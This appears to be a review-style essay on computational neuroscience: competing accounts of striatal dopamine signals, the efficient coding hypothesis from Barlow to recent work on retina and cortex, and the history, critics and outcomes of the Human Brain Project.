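Romo and Schultz's neurons didn't respond to the monkey's reach, but dopamine in the tail of the striatum, towards the back, does follow movement. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. They found that dopamine there signals the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly it already tended to take that action. If a mouse goes left after a certain sound 20% of the time, the error when it goes left is 0.8. Once it goes left 95% of the time, the error is 0.05. This signal strengthens whatever the mouse does repeatedly, whether or not it is rewarded. The signal alone can't teach the mouse which action is rewarded, but it can make an action habitual once the mouse has learned it through the reward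 signal.

Schultz's *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015) described dopamine neurons as emitting a global reward signal. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) measured dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either had anything to do with reward. The release correlated with how wrong the rats' predictions were. These results suggest that dopamine signals different prediction errors, about rewards, actions and events, in different parts of the striatum. Each is still the difference between what happened and what was predicted, but the predictions aren't only about reward.

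### Learning backwards from the reward

The most serious challenge comes from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), who reject the TD error altogether in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They argue that when something important happens, such as a reward, animals look back in memory for what came before it, rather than mainly learning what follows a cue.

The two directions can give very different numbers. Suppose a bell rings 100 times, food follows 10 of the rings, and food never comes without a ring. The chance of food after a bell is 10%, but the chance that a bell preceded the food is 100%. An animal that stores the backward figure can work out the forward one with Bayes' rule:

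P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

With the bell, this is 1 × 10/100, or 0.1. On this account, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning. In most of the classic experiments, the cue comes before nearly every reward and reward follows nearly every cue, so both accounts predict much the same dopamine responses.

Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests in which the accounts differ. They measured dopamine release in mice with a fluorescent sensor in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest. All eleven results favoured the retrospective account. These six show the range:

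| Experiment | Prediction if dopamine is a TD error | Prediction of the retrospective account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice that have never had sugar in a laboratory get it at random times, every 12 seconds on average | Response to sugar falls slightly | Response rises | Rose in every mouse |
| A random reward comes after a longer gap than usual | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
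| The delay between cue and sugar grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| A second cue comes during the wait for the first cue's reward | Dip | Weaker but positive response | Weaker but positive |
| Mice learn that a cue predicts sugar | Response moves back in time from sugar to cue | Response grows at the cue | Grew at the cue |
| A laser suppresses dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward | No learning, and a dip at the first cue | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

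The first result is especially hard to reconcile with the TD theory. The error is largest when a reward is completely unexpected, so the response to sugar should start at its maximum. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to learn that sugar was good. The fifth result is less secure. In the worked example, the error does move through the pause on its way to the light, and another group had reported such a gradual shift in mice in 2022.

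Defenders of TD learning can also change the list of states. Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that TD learning might fit their data with some unknown choice of states, but objected that the theory is unfalsifiable if its defenders can choose any states they like. They claimed to have refuted only the versions of TD learning that use the usual states.

### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Uchida's laboratory replied with an experiment on contingency, meaning how much a cue changes the chance of reward. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that an odour led to water 75% of the time. They then gave two groups equal amounts of extra water between those trials, without warning in one group and after a different odour in the other. The first odour now preceded half of all rewards in both groups,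 so simply counting back from rewards to that odour gives the same figure for each. But only the mice given water without warning licked less at the first odour, and their dopamine response to it fell much more than the other group's.

TD learning can explain the drop if the time between trials counts as a state with its own value. Suppose the odour has a value of 0.75 and the wait before it 0.1, so the response to the odour is about 0.65. If free water raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the response falls to 0.35. Explaining why announced water has less effect is harder. A model mouse that times the whole session perfectly would show a drop in both groups, because the next water is equally far off at every moment. In the model that fitted best, the mouse has only a probabilistic estimate of which part of the trial it is in. Qian and colleagues answered the charge of unfalsifiability by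 training artificial networks on TD errors without giving them a list of states. The networks developed states much like those in the best hand-made model.

The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) took this as confirmation of the TD rule. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* provides some independent support. Mice chose between two options whose quality switched without notice, and dopamine best matched errors calculated from beliefs about which option was currently better.

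Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) also replied for the other side, in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They suggest that the mice partly treated the two odours as one, since both led to water. Every signalled reward would then still seem to follow the same odour, which would protect the first association. Both laboratories' data contain evidence of such generalisation. But adding it after the fact is the same sort of repair as adding states to TD learning, and it means the contingency experiment does little to decide between the two theories.

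The new experiments in the same paper are more informative. When a cue stops leading to reward, animals soon stop responding to it, but they relearn quickly if the rewards return, so some memory must survive. On the retrospective account, the backward association changes only when a reward arrives, so giving rewards without the cue should erase it. Jeong and colleagues taught mice that two tones led to sugar, then played one tone without sugar until the mice ignored it. Mice that had only this training relearned within a few trials. Mice that also got sugar after the other tone relearned as slowly as they had first learned, and 40% never relearned. This erasure failed when a laser suppressed dopamine neurons at the time of the sugar.

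A TD theorist could say that a session with sugar feels like the original training, so the mice overwrite the old memory instead of storing a new one. So the researchers separated the two stages by days in another group, which stopped responding to the first tone and only later got sugar after the other tone. If the memory had survived the first stage, as it did in mice that had only that stage, then on the TD account later rewards with a different tone should not affect it. But they did affect it, and relearning was slow. The kind of network that Qian and colleagues had used also failed to reproduce the basic difference between the groups.

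The other strong test varied the time between rewards. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice with the same tone and the same sugar but different gaps between trials. Mice needed 94 trials to learn with 60-second gaps and 8.8 with 600-second gaps. For gaps from 30 to 600 seconds, lengthening the gap reduced the number of trials proportionally, so the total time to learn stayed about the same. With one-hour gaps, mice needed 3.6 trials, more than the 1.3 this rule predicted.

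TD learning allows α to grow with the gap but doesn't explain why it should. On the retrospective account, it should grow because, if an animal updates its memory only at rewards and each update has to reflect the same stretch of past time, rarer updates must each count for more. This also implies that α should depend on the gap between rewards, not the gap between cues. Burke and colleagues tested this by leaving out half of the rewards while keeping the tones 60 seconds apart. Learning took 45 rewards, compared with predictions of about 44 if the spacing of rewards matters and about 91 if the spacing of tones does.

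They also looked at which response develops first. In the worked example, leaving out the juice on trial 3 would cause a dip of 0.75, when the response to the light is only 0.25. In the mice with half the rewards, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after about 107. Burke and colleagues concede that some modified TD model might learn that a reward will come before learning its timing, but the standard one does not.

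Both papers come from the laboratory that proposed the retrospective account, so a test by its critics would be very useful. Another problem is that dopamine may directly drive licking, the behaviour that everyone measures, which would make licking a poor independent check on what a mouse has learned. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* finds that when unannounced rewards weaken a cue, mice's licking follows their dopamine rather than the cue's value.

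The 1997 model, which has states only between cue and reward, can't be right about the accumbens. The broader idea that dopamine signals some mismatch between expectation and event is much better supported, and even the retrospective account includes prediction errors about how often events occur. We don't yet know whether the accumbens computes a TD error over a richer set of states. A defender of TD learning most needs to explain Burke's timing rule and the erasure by later rewards.

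Without two sets of equations to compare, few people would have thought to run the experiments that could settle the question, such as giving a mouse sugar two days after it has stopped listening for a tone.

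## What did efficient coding explain about sensory neurons?

Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural signals as their limited resources allow. To test it, researchers measure the scenes or sounds an animal encounters, calculate the best way to encode them, and only then compare the result with real neurons. This approach gave very accurate predictions for the eyes of flies and mammals, and a good account of one type of cell in the primary visual cortex (V1). The results are less convincing deeper in the brain, partly because it is harder to say what a code there should be efficient at.

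### Barlow's hypothesis

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, compared physiologists who study the senses to someone who examines a bird's wing without knowing that birds fly. That person could describe the feathers and muscles correctly and still be puzzled by the wing. Barlow wanted ideas about what the relay stations between the sense organs and the cortex are for. He suggested that they pick out stimuli of special importance, such as a small moving object for a hungry frog, but the idea he developed furthest was that they remove redundancy.

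In information theory, a message with probability P carries −log₂ P bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and an event with one chance in eight carries 3. Redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) illustrates this with written English. If the 26 letters and the space were equally common and independent, each would carry about 4.75 bits. But some letters are much more common than others, as E is compared with Z, which lowers the average to 4.03 bits. Each letter also depends on its neighbours (H often follows T), which lowers the average further to about 1.4 bits and makes English roughly 70% redundant. In the 1950s, engineers who studied television pictures estimated that natural images are more than 90% redundant, because neighbouring points usually have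 similar brightness.

Sensory relays could save spikes by using few of them for common messages and more for rare ones. Newspapers also leave out what readers expect. Barlow pointed out that when a newspaper doesn't report last night's sunset, nobody concludes that the sun didn't set. Suppose two fibres, A and B, enter a relay. In 100 moments, neither fires 80 times, both fire 12 times, A fires alone 7 times and B fires alone once. The inputs use 32 spikes. The relay has two output fibres, X and Y, and sends nothing when neither input fires, X when both fire, Y when A fires alone, and both X and Y when B fires alone. The output uses 21 spikes and loses no information. Fibre Y fires whenever A and B differ, but an experimenter would struggle to discover this by testing each input separately.

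Barlow offered no experimental evidence in the paper and ignored noise in the neurons. He called his suggestions "orientating ideas". To turn redundancy reduction into a numerical prediction, someone had to measure what a particular animal sees.

### The fly's eye

Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, applied efficient coding to large monopolar cells, which lie just behind the light receptors in a fly's compound eye. These cells respond to contrast, which is how much brighter or darker a point is than its surroundings, as a fraction of the average brightness. Each cell has only a limited number of response levels that other cells could distinguish. If it is too sensitive, strong contrasts all produce its maximum response, and if it is not sensitive enough, faint contrasts all produce nearly the same response. The cell conveys the most information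 when it uses every level equally often.

Suppose a cell has four response levels and contrasts range from −1 to +1. Of every 100 contrasts, 5 lie below −0.5, 20 between −0.5 and −0.1, and 25 between −0.1 and 0, and the positive side mirrors this. The table compares a cell that divides the range evenly with one that divides it according to how common the contrasts are.

| Response level | Even division | How often the cell uses it | Division by frequency | How often the cell uses it |
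|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 5% | −1 to −0.1 | 25% |
| 2 | −0.5 to 0 | 45% | −0.1 to 0 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5 | 45% | 0 to 0.1 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.5 to 1 | 5% | 0.1 to 1 | 25% |
| Information per response | 1.47 bits | | 2 bits | |

With many levels, the rule becomes a smooth curve:

response to contrast c = maximum response × fraction of natural contrasts below c

That fraction is the cumulative distribution of contrasts. The curve is steepest where contrasts are most common, so the cell is most sensitive to changes in contrast within that range.

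Laughlin measured contrasts along horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation and used their cumulative distribution as the predicted response curve. He then recorded the cells' responses to sudden increases and decreases in light. The average responses were close to the prediction, whose shape came entirely from the contrast measurements. Few predictions in neuroscience depend so little on the data they are meant to explain, though this test covered only one type of cell in bright light, when noise matters little.

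### The retina, and why noise changes the best filter

In mammals, light receptors pass signals through the retina to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. A typical ganglion cell has a receptive field (the region of the image that affects it) with a centre and a surround. Light in the centre may excite the cell while light in the surround inhibits it. Under uniform light these effects nearly cancel, so the cell responds little to brightness that could be predicted from neighbouring cells' signals.

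Theorists can calculate the best receptive field by treating an image as a sum of striped patterns, from coarse to fine. In natural scenes, the strength of the stripes is inversely proportional to their fineness. If stripes at 1 cycle per degree of visual angle have a strength of 100, stripes at 20 cycles per degree have a strength of about 5. A filter that amplifies each pattern in proportion to its fineness makes them all equally strong. This step, which engineers call whitening, removes the correlations between neighbouring cells.

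Whitening also amplifies noise, which becomes a problem in dim light. Suppose noise has a strength of 1 at every fineness. At 20 cycles per degree, the filter multiplies both signal and noise by 20, so a signal of 5 and noise of 1 become 100 and 20, which is tolerable. But photons arrive at random, so a count that averages 10,000 varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that averages 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. In light a hundred times dimmer, noise is therefore ten times larger relative to the signal, and the same filter would produce a signal of 100 and noise of 200.

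Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, argued that the retina whitens its input only as far as noise allows. In bright light, the best filter amplifies stripes up to a certain fineness and suppresses finer ones. As the light dims, it should stop amplifying fine detail and average over an area instead. Recordings from cats and monkeys show this change. The theory also predicts that in dimmer light, people's sensitivity to coarse patterns stays the same, while their sensitivity to fine patterns falls with the square root of the light level.

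Atick calls the comparison with human vision a "parameter-free prediction". That is generous, because he had to set several constants, though he kept them the same at every light level. The predicted curves agree well with what people can see. They match single ganglion cells less closely, because the stripe width those cells prefer shifts less with light level than the theory predicts.

Atick also applies the theory to colour. In monkeys, the sensitivities of the red and green receptors peak only about 30 nanometres apart, so the difference between their signals is weak and noisy. In goldfish, the peaks are about 90 nanometres apart and the difference is larger. Atick uses this to explain why many primate ganglion cells compare red in the centre with green in the surround, or the reverse, while goldfish have cells that compare the two colours in both places. He had to assume a simple form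 for the correlations between receptors, because little was known about them.

Efficient coding also helped explain the number of cell types. When the response curves of similar neurons are steeper than a critical value, the best code splits the neurons into groups with different thresholds. *Critical and maximally informative encoding between neural populations in the retina* (2014) reports that Off cells, which respond to darkening, have curves steeper than this value, while On cells have shallower ones.

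### Sparse coding and the visual cortex

Whitening removes correlations between pairs of points, but a photograph has more structure than that. If a programmer keeps the strength of every striped pattern in a photograph but shuffles their positions, the pairwise correlations survive and the edges disappear. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for a code that would capture the edges too. They conjectured that a few elements from a large set are enough to describe any natural image. In its simplest form, their method minimises:

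‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Here x is a list of the brightness values in a small patch of an image. Each column of D is a small image, or element, and z lists how strongly the code uses each one, so Dz is the reconstructed patch. The squared error, ‖x − Dz‖², grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The penalty, λ Σ|zᵢ|, grows with the total activity in z, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error.

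The penalty favours codes in which few elements are active. Activities of 1 and 0 have the same sum of squares as two activities of 0.71, but their absolute values add up to 1 instead of 1.41. The penalty also sets the activities of weak elements to zero. If an element of length 1 doesn't overlap with the others and matches the patch with strength b, its best activity is b − λ/2, or zero if b is less than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a match of 1 gives an activity of 0.8 and a match of 0.15 gives none. When elements overlap, activity in one can reduce the best activity of another, because both can account for the same part of the patch.

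To learn the elements, a program finds the best z for each patch with D fixed, then adjusts D slightly to reduce the remaining error. It must also control the size of the elements, because otherwise it could avoid most of the penalty by making every element larger and every activity smaller.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random elements on about 400,000 presentations of 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten whitened photographs of the American northwest. Nearly all the elements became small striped patches at various angles, like the ones that "simple cells" in V1 prefer. But the learned fields were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for real cells. The published set used the penalty log(1 + z²) rather than absolute values, which gave similar results.

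The method also recovered the correct elements from artificial images that Olshausen and Field had built from known elements. This check is useful, but it shows only that the method works when the data really are sparse combinations. The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers later trained on this objective, using an artificial network's activations instead of pixels as x.

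### Efficient at what?

The theory fits simple cells less closely than it fits the retina. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) tested several penalties, and all of them produced mostly units with a sharp preference for one angle. Real cells in macaque monkeys range much more evenly from sharp to broad. Olshausen and Field also did not explain why some simple cells prefer one direction of movement. It is also unclear how much redundancy oriented filters remove beyond what whitening removes. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) notes that earlier estimates of the extra gain ranged from insignificant to more than 100%. If the gain is very small, reducing redundancy is a weak explanation for why the cortex has simple cells.

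The cortex also has far more cells than incoming nerve fibres, which is odd if its purpose is to compress. Barlow knew this in 1961 and argued that spreading a message over more cells can reduce the total number of spikes. Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, he conceded that he had overemphasised compression and economy in the number of neurons. He had come to think that redundancy mattered because an animal can use it to learn which things tend to occur together.

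Saving spikes may still be important. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) cites an estimate that the cortex has only enough energy to keep well under 1% of its neurons active at once. But a code that saves energy isn't necessarily the one that transmits the most information, and *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (2019) warns against confusing the two.

Efficient coding's prediction depends on the goal, even for the same stimulus and the same neurons. In *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality*, Manning, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied binocular disparity, the small difference between a point's positions in the two eyes' images, which helps people judge depth. Small disparities are much more common than large ones. The precision with which a population of neurons represents a disparity should be proportional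 to the square of its probability if the goal is to maximise information, but to the square root if the goal is to tell disparities apart as well as possible. If one disparity is four times as common as another, the neurons should represent it 16 times as precisely under the first goal but only twice as precisely under the second.

Manning and colleagues analysed 1,007 macaque neurons and compared them with the disparities that people encountered while making a sandwich or walking outdoors. For sandwich-making, the best-fitting power was about 1.5 in V1 and 1.6 in V2, the next area. In MT, an area further along, the power was lower for both activities, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. This fits their prediction that early areas preserve information while later ones support discrimination. The result supports only the direction of the change, because the powers themselves depend on the activity.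 If defenders of efficient coding could choose a new goal for every area, they would have as much freedom to fit the data as TD theorists who can choose any list of states.

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, argue that efficient coding also applies to deeper visual areas. They stated the goal in advance, which was to keep the features that vary most across natural images. Each layer of their 11-layer network applies fixed edge-like filters and keeps the most variable combinations of their outputs. The network learned from 10,000 unlabelled images. People saw images that strongly activated or suppressed a unit in the last layer, and had to match them with others that did the same. They were right 87% of the time, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 96% for one trained on a million labelled images. Guessing would give 50%. Learning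 from just 1,000 images also improved predictions of fMRI responses in people's higher visual areas.

These results suggest that image statistics can shape more than edge detectors. But Passi and colleagues built the edge filters in, and their learning rule is principal components analysis, which Olshausen and Field had rejected for V1 because it doesn't produce localised filters. The study supports a family of related hypotheses more than a single principle.

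Price and Gavornik (2022), in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, complain that researchers who study the cortex use the same terms to mean different things. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, clear up some of this confusion. They show that one framework can describe sparse coding, predictive coding (in which neurons signal departures from a prediction) and divisive normalisation (in which the activity of a group of neurons scales down each neuron's response).

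### Adding a task

In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) add the animal's task to the calculation. They argue that a few biological constraints, combined with a task, can predict the tuning of single neurons. The most important constraints are that firing rates can't be negative and that spikes and strong synapses use energy.

Suppose two neurons must represent two independent quantities, x and y, each anywhere between −1 and 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, it needs a baseline of 1 to keep its firing from going negative, and the two neurons' average total firing is 2. The neurons could instead represent the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, from which other neurons could recover x and y equally well. But each mixture can fall to −1.41, so the baselines must be higher and the average total firing is 2.83. The code that needs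 the least firing therefore gives each neuron one quantity. If x and y are never extreme at the same time, the mixtures need lower baselines and this advantage shrinks or disappears. Whittington and Dorrell use similar arguments to explain grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around and may help it track its position from its own movements.

Whittington and Dorrell also claim that researchers can infer a network's algorithm from its neurons' responses. In one example, an artificial network must answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A third input also reveals the answer, because its value differs by Δ between the yes and no cases. When Δ is large, the network relies on the third input and represents the four possible cases with two neurons. When Δ is small, it uses four neurons, one for each case. Whittington and Dorrell show that pressure to save energy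 can produce this switch on its own, and researchers can tell which method the network uses by looking at individual neurons.

The example is convincing partly because the experimenters chose the task and knew both solutions. Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis about brains as "a long way from substantiated". Their best cases come from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, where experimenters can define a task such as tracking position or remembering a sequence. They think vision needs much more work, because researchers often don't know what the task is.

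## What did the Human Brain Project promise, and what did it deliver?

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), wanted to rebuild brain tissue in a computer from measurements of its parts and then find out what it could do, whereas efficient coding starts from a hypothesis about what neurons are for. His Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, worked mainly on rats and mice. In 2013 he became director of the much larger Human Brain Project, which he said would simulate a human brain at the level of its cells within a decade. The project ended in 2023 without doing so. It produced detailed brain atlases, models that may help epilepsy surgeons, unusual computers and a shared research platform called EBRAINS.

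### How Blue Brain built a piece of cortex

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of a block of cortex from a two-week-old rat. The block is about 2 millimetres high, has a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres and lies in the area that handles touch from the hind legs. Earlier studies had found 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for all the synapses. The team counted again and found about 108,700 per cubic millimetre. At that density, the block would hold about 31,500 neurons, and the main version of the model has 31,346.

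To find out what kinds of neuron to put in the block, the team recorded from more than 14,000 cells in slices of rat brain and injected them with dye. Only 2,052 were stained well enough to classify, and the team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. They sorted the cells into 55 types by shape and 11 by firing pattern, with 207 combinations of the two.

Because nobody had a wiring diagram of this tissue, a program placed the model neurons in the block and found about 638 million points where an axon touched a dendrite. Real neurons form synapses at only a small fraction of such points, so the program removed some at random. It then disconnected pairs of cells that touched at too few points, because connected neurons usually share several synapses. Finally, it removed more connections until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements. About 37 million synapses remained,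 or one for every 17 of the original points, and they connected 8 million pairs of cells.

| Part of the model | What the team could measure | How they filled the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of neurons | 1,009 traced cells | Made copies with slightly different branch angles and lengths |
| Firing patterns | Recordings from more than 3,900 cells | Fitted equations to example cells and reused them in others of the same type |
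| Wiring | Connections between some types of cell | Put synapses where branches touch, then removed most of them by rule |
| How a synapse changes during a rapid series of spikes | Some types of connection | Applied rules to broad classes and gave the rest the most common behaviour |
| Strength of synapses | A small minority of connection types | Used the average for a broad class, such as all connections between excitatory cells |

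The 55 types of cell allow 3,025 possible types of connection, of which the program classified 1,941 as biologically plausible. No one had measured the strength of the synapses for the vast majority. The model used Hodgkin-Huxley-type equations for each neuron, with up to 13 types of ion channel.

Filling gaps by rule makes sense if cells of the same class behave alike, and the team could check this in some cases. They calculated that the block should contain 184 million synapses, including those from fibres that enter from outside, and a separate estimate from electron microscopy gave 182 million. The model's responses matched real ones less closely, with a correlation of 0.6 across ten types of connection that the team had not used to set the synaptic strengths.

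### What the simulated tissue did

The most convincing result concerns calcium, which makes synapses more likely to release neurotransmitter. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has. At that level, the neurons in a virtual slice of about 140,000 cells fired together in bursts roughly once a second, as they do in real slices. When the team halved the calcium, the firing became irregular. They then lowered the calcium around real slices and saw the same change. In the model, this happens because lowering the calcium weakens excitation more than inhibition.

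The model also roughly reproduced several findings from live animals. After a simulated whisker touch, most of the responding cells fired within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally fired first. Some neurons fired in step with the whole population, while others fired independently of it. Excitation and inhibition in a cell rose and fell together and largely cancelled out, which helps explain why neurons that share many inputs can still fire at different times.

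Much simpler models had already shown some of this. Markram and colleagues acknowledge that theorists already knew the balance of excitation and inhibition could change a network's state, and that a 2010 model by Alfonso Renart and others had shown how the cancelling could work. The detailed model added information about particular parts of the tissue, such as that silencing the upper layers made firing more synchronous and silencing the deeper layers made it less so.

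Markram and colleagues emphasise that they got these results without tuning any parameters. This is true of the comparisons with live animals, although the team had earlier doubled or tripled published synaptic strengths because the responses of single cells were too small. They also ran those comparisons at calcium levels close to the point where bursts begin. When they lowered the calcium further, one of the effects, a precise firing order among groups of three neurons, disappeared.

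The model did not reproduce the alternation between active and silent periods that experimenters see in the cortex of living animals. It had no glia (the brain's other main class of cells), no chemicals such as dopamine that alter how neurons respond, and no lasting changes in synapses, so it could not learn. About 80% of the synapses in a real block like this come from neurons outside it. The simulation included a few of these, from the thalamus, and replaced the rest with a steady current.

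All this limits what we can learn about function from the model. Markram and colleagues found that many single neurons could distinguish between inputs that arrived at different places, if the places were at least 150 micrometres apart. That shows what information the cells carry, but not what a rat does with it. In Marr's terms, the reconstruction is a very detailed account of the implementation. Markram and colleagues suggested which network states might suit which kinds of processing, but they didn't identify a problem that this piece of cortex solves or an algorithm for solving it.

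### A human brain within a decade

In 2013, the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of its first two "flagship" programmes. Markram's team had not yet published its simulation of a block of rat brain, and a human brain has about 2.7 million times as many neurons as that block. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) described the central aim as simulating tens of billions of neurons and put the planned cost at €1.19 billion over ten years.

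The grant proposal was more cautious than Markram's public statements. Its aim was to build computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain" (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, 2024). Someone could therefore judge the project a success in 2023 by the proposal's aims, but not by Markram's. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal" (*Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Scientific American, 2023, reprinted from Nature).

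Within a year, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a subproject on cognitive neuroscience (the study of how brains perceive, remember and decide) from the plan for the next round of funding. Eighteen laboratories left as a result. On 7 July 2014, 154 neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They objected to the project's narrow approach, governance and lack of openness. They wanted a transparent review or, if the Commission couldn't provide one, for the money to go to grants for individual researchers. If neither happened, they would boycott the partnering projects, which were supposed to bring in about half of the funding.

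Theorists as well as experimenters signed the letter, including Peter Dayan, who had helped develop the prediction-error theory of dopamine, and Renart, whose simple model Blue Brain's simulation would later confirm. Another signatory, Zachary Mainen, told Scientific American that the project had no "realistic plan for understanding brain function" (*Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*). Members of the project replied that the letter divided the field, but they invited the signatories to discuss their concerns (New Electronics, *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*).

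The list of signatures grew to more than 800, and the project set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists. All but two agreed with the critics almost point by point, Scientific American reported in October 2015. The committee's report, published in March 2015, called the project visionary but "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole human brain and about medical benefits, according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015). The committee did support the plan to build shared software and databases. It asked for fewer, more achievable goals and for the return of cognitive neuroscience, because the project's simulations would be harder to check without it. It also criticised how much power Markram held. According to the report, as quoted in Pesquisa FAPESP, he sat on every body that made, carried out or supervised the project's decisions, and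 he appointed members of the management team.

The board of directors had already voted on 26 February to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). A larger board took over. The anatomist Katrin Amunts, who leads the human brain atlas work, became scientific director in 2016, and an open competition brought in new groups to study cognition. The project also launched six computing platforms that year, for tasks such as simulation and robotics, and later combined them into EBRAINS, which opened in 2019. By then the project's main aim was to give other scientists data and tools, and simulating a whole human brain was no longer a practical target.

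### How much it cost

The Human Brain Project received €607 million, well short of the €1 billion or more it had expected. Sources disagree about how much of this came from the EU. The Nature feature says €406 million, which leaves €201 million from elsewhere. Pipa and colleagues, who wrote their assessment for the Commission, call the entire €607 million EU funding. The Nature figure is more plausible, because it separates the EU's share from the total and because the original plan relied on large contributions from national governments. Research Professional News noted in 2015 that the mediators had warned of reluctant national agencies and reduced EU funding just as the project's scientific goals were widening.

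### What the reviewers and the critics saw

Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five experts, rated the project highly. They singled out an atlas of the human brain with more than 200 maps of different areas. To make it, anatomists cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and marked where the arrangement of cells changed. Because they used several brains, the maps also give the probability that a given point belongs to a given area. Researchers can link the maps to data on genes, receptors and nerve fibres.

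The panel was also impressed by personalised models of epilepsy. When drugs don't control a patient's seizures, surgeons may be able to help by removing the tissue where the seizures start, if they can find it. To build a model, researchers scan the patient's brain to estimate how strongly its regions connect, and represent each region with a few equations that can produce seizure-like activity. They then adjust the equations' parameters until the model matches recordings from electrodes inside the patient's brain. The resulting values suggest which regions start the seizures. A French trial with an expected 356 patients began in 2019 to test whether using these models improves surgery, and the panel was still waiting for its results in 2024.

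The panel also favoured EBRAINS and two neuromorphic computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, whose hardware imitates networks of spiking neurons. An ordinary supercomputer can take several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network, which makes it impractical to study learning over hours or days. SpiNNaker uses a very large number of small processors and can run some networks in real time. BrainScaleS uses analogue circuits to run faster than real time. Both machines existed before the Human Brain Project, which paid for much of the software that let outside researchers use them and supported the next generation of both.

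Researchers who wanted a better understanding of the brain were less satisfied. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project who had criticised industrial-scale neuroscience in a 2017 essay, told Nature that he saw only "bits of the brain". Fred Wolf, a theoretical physicist who left after signing the open letter, said that ten years of work should have produced a conceptual breakthrough but had not. David Hansel, another signatory, complained that the project never had a list of reasonable questions, because its goal was basically "to understand the brain".

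Markram answered that controversy naturally follows when science takes a new direction, and that some neuroscientists hadn't been ready to unite behind a single vision. John Ngai, who directs the US BRAIN Initiative, defended gathering data without a hypothesis when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. He also considered EBRAINS a valuable tool.

None of these people is neutral. Wolf and Hansel had opposed the project since 2014, and Ngai runs a programme that develops tools for collecting data. The expert panel's members had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and the three interviewees they name all worked in it. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* accurately describes the panel's conclusion as strongly positive, but the assessment's detailed chapters support much of what Frégnac said. Pipa and colleagues found that research on cognition had no clear connection to the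 rest of the project and that work on brain-inspired AI was "quite fragmented". They wrote that the whole-brain models could not yet represent processes such as cognition, and that the field had plenty of data on how synapses change but no theory to connect it.

The two sides therefore agree about most of the facts. The atlas and a computer that runs spiking networks quickly are both useful whether or not anyone has a theory of the cortex, but Wolf wanted the money to produce something else.

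### EBRAINS and Blue Brain since then

In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, then reopened the competition in June. EBRAINS got the money, and a follow-up project, EBRAINS 2.0, began in January 2024 with funding until 2026. The platform had 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions in September 2023 and more than 10,000 users the following year. Pipa and colleagues caution that these figures may include people who logged in only once and don't show how many users came from outside the Human Brain Project.

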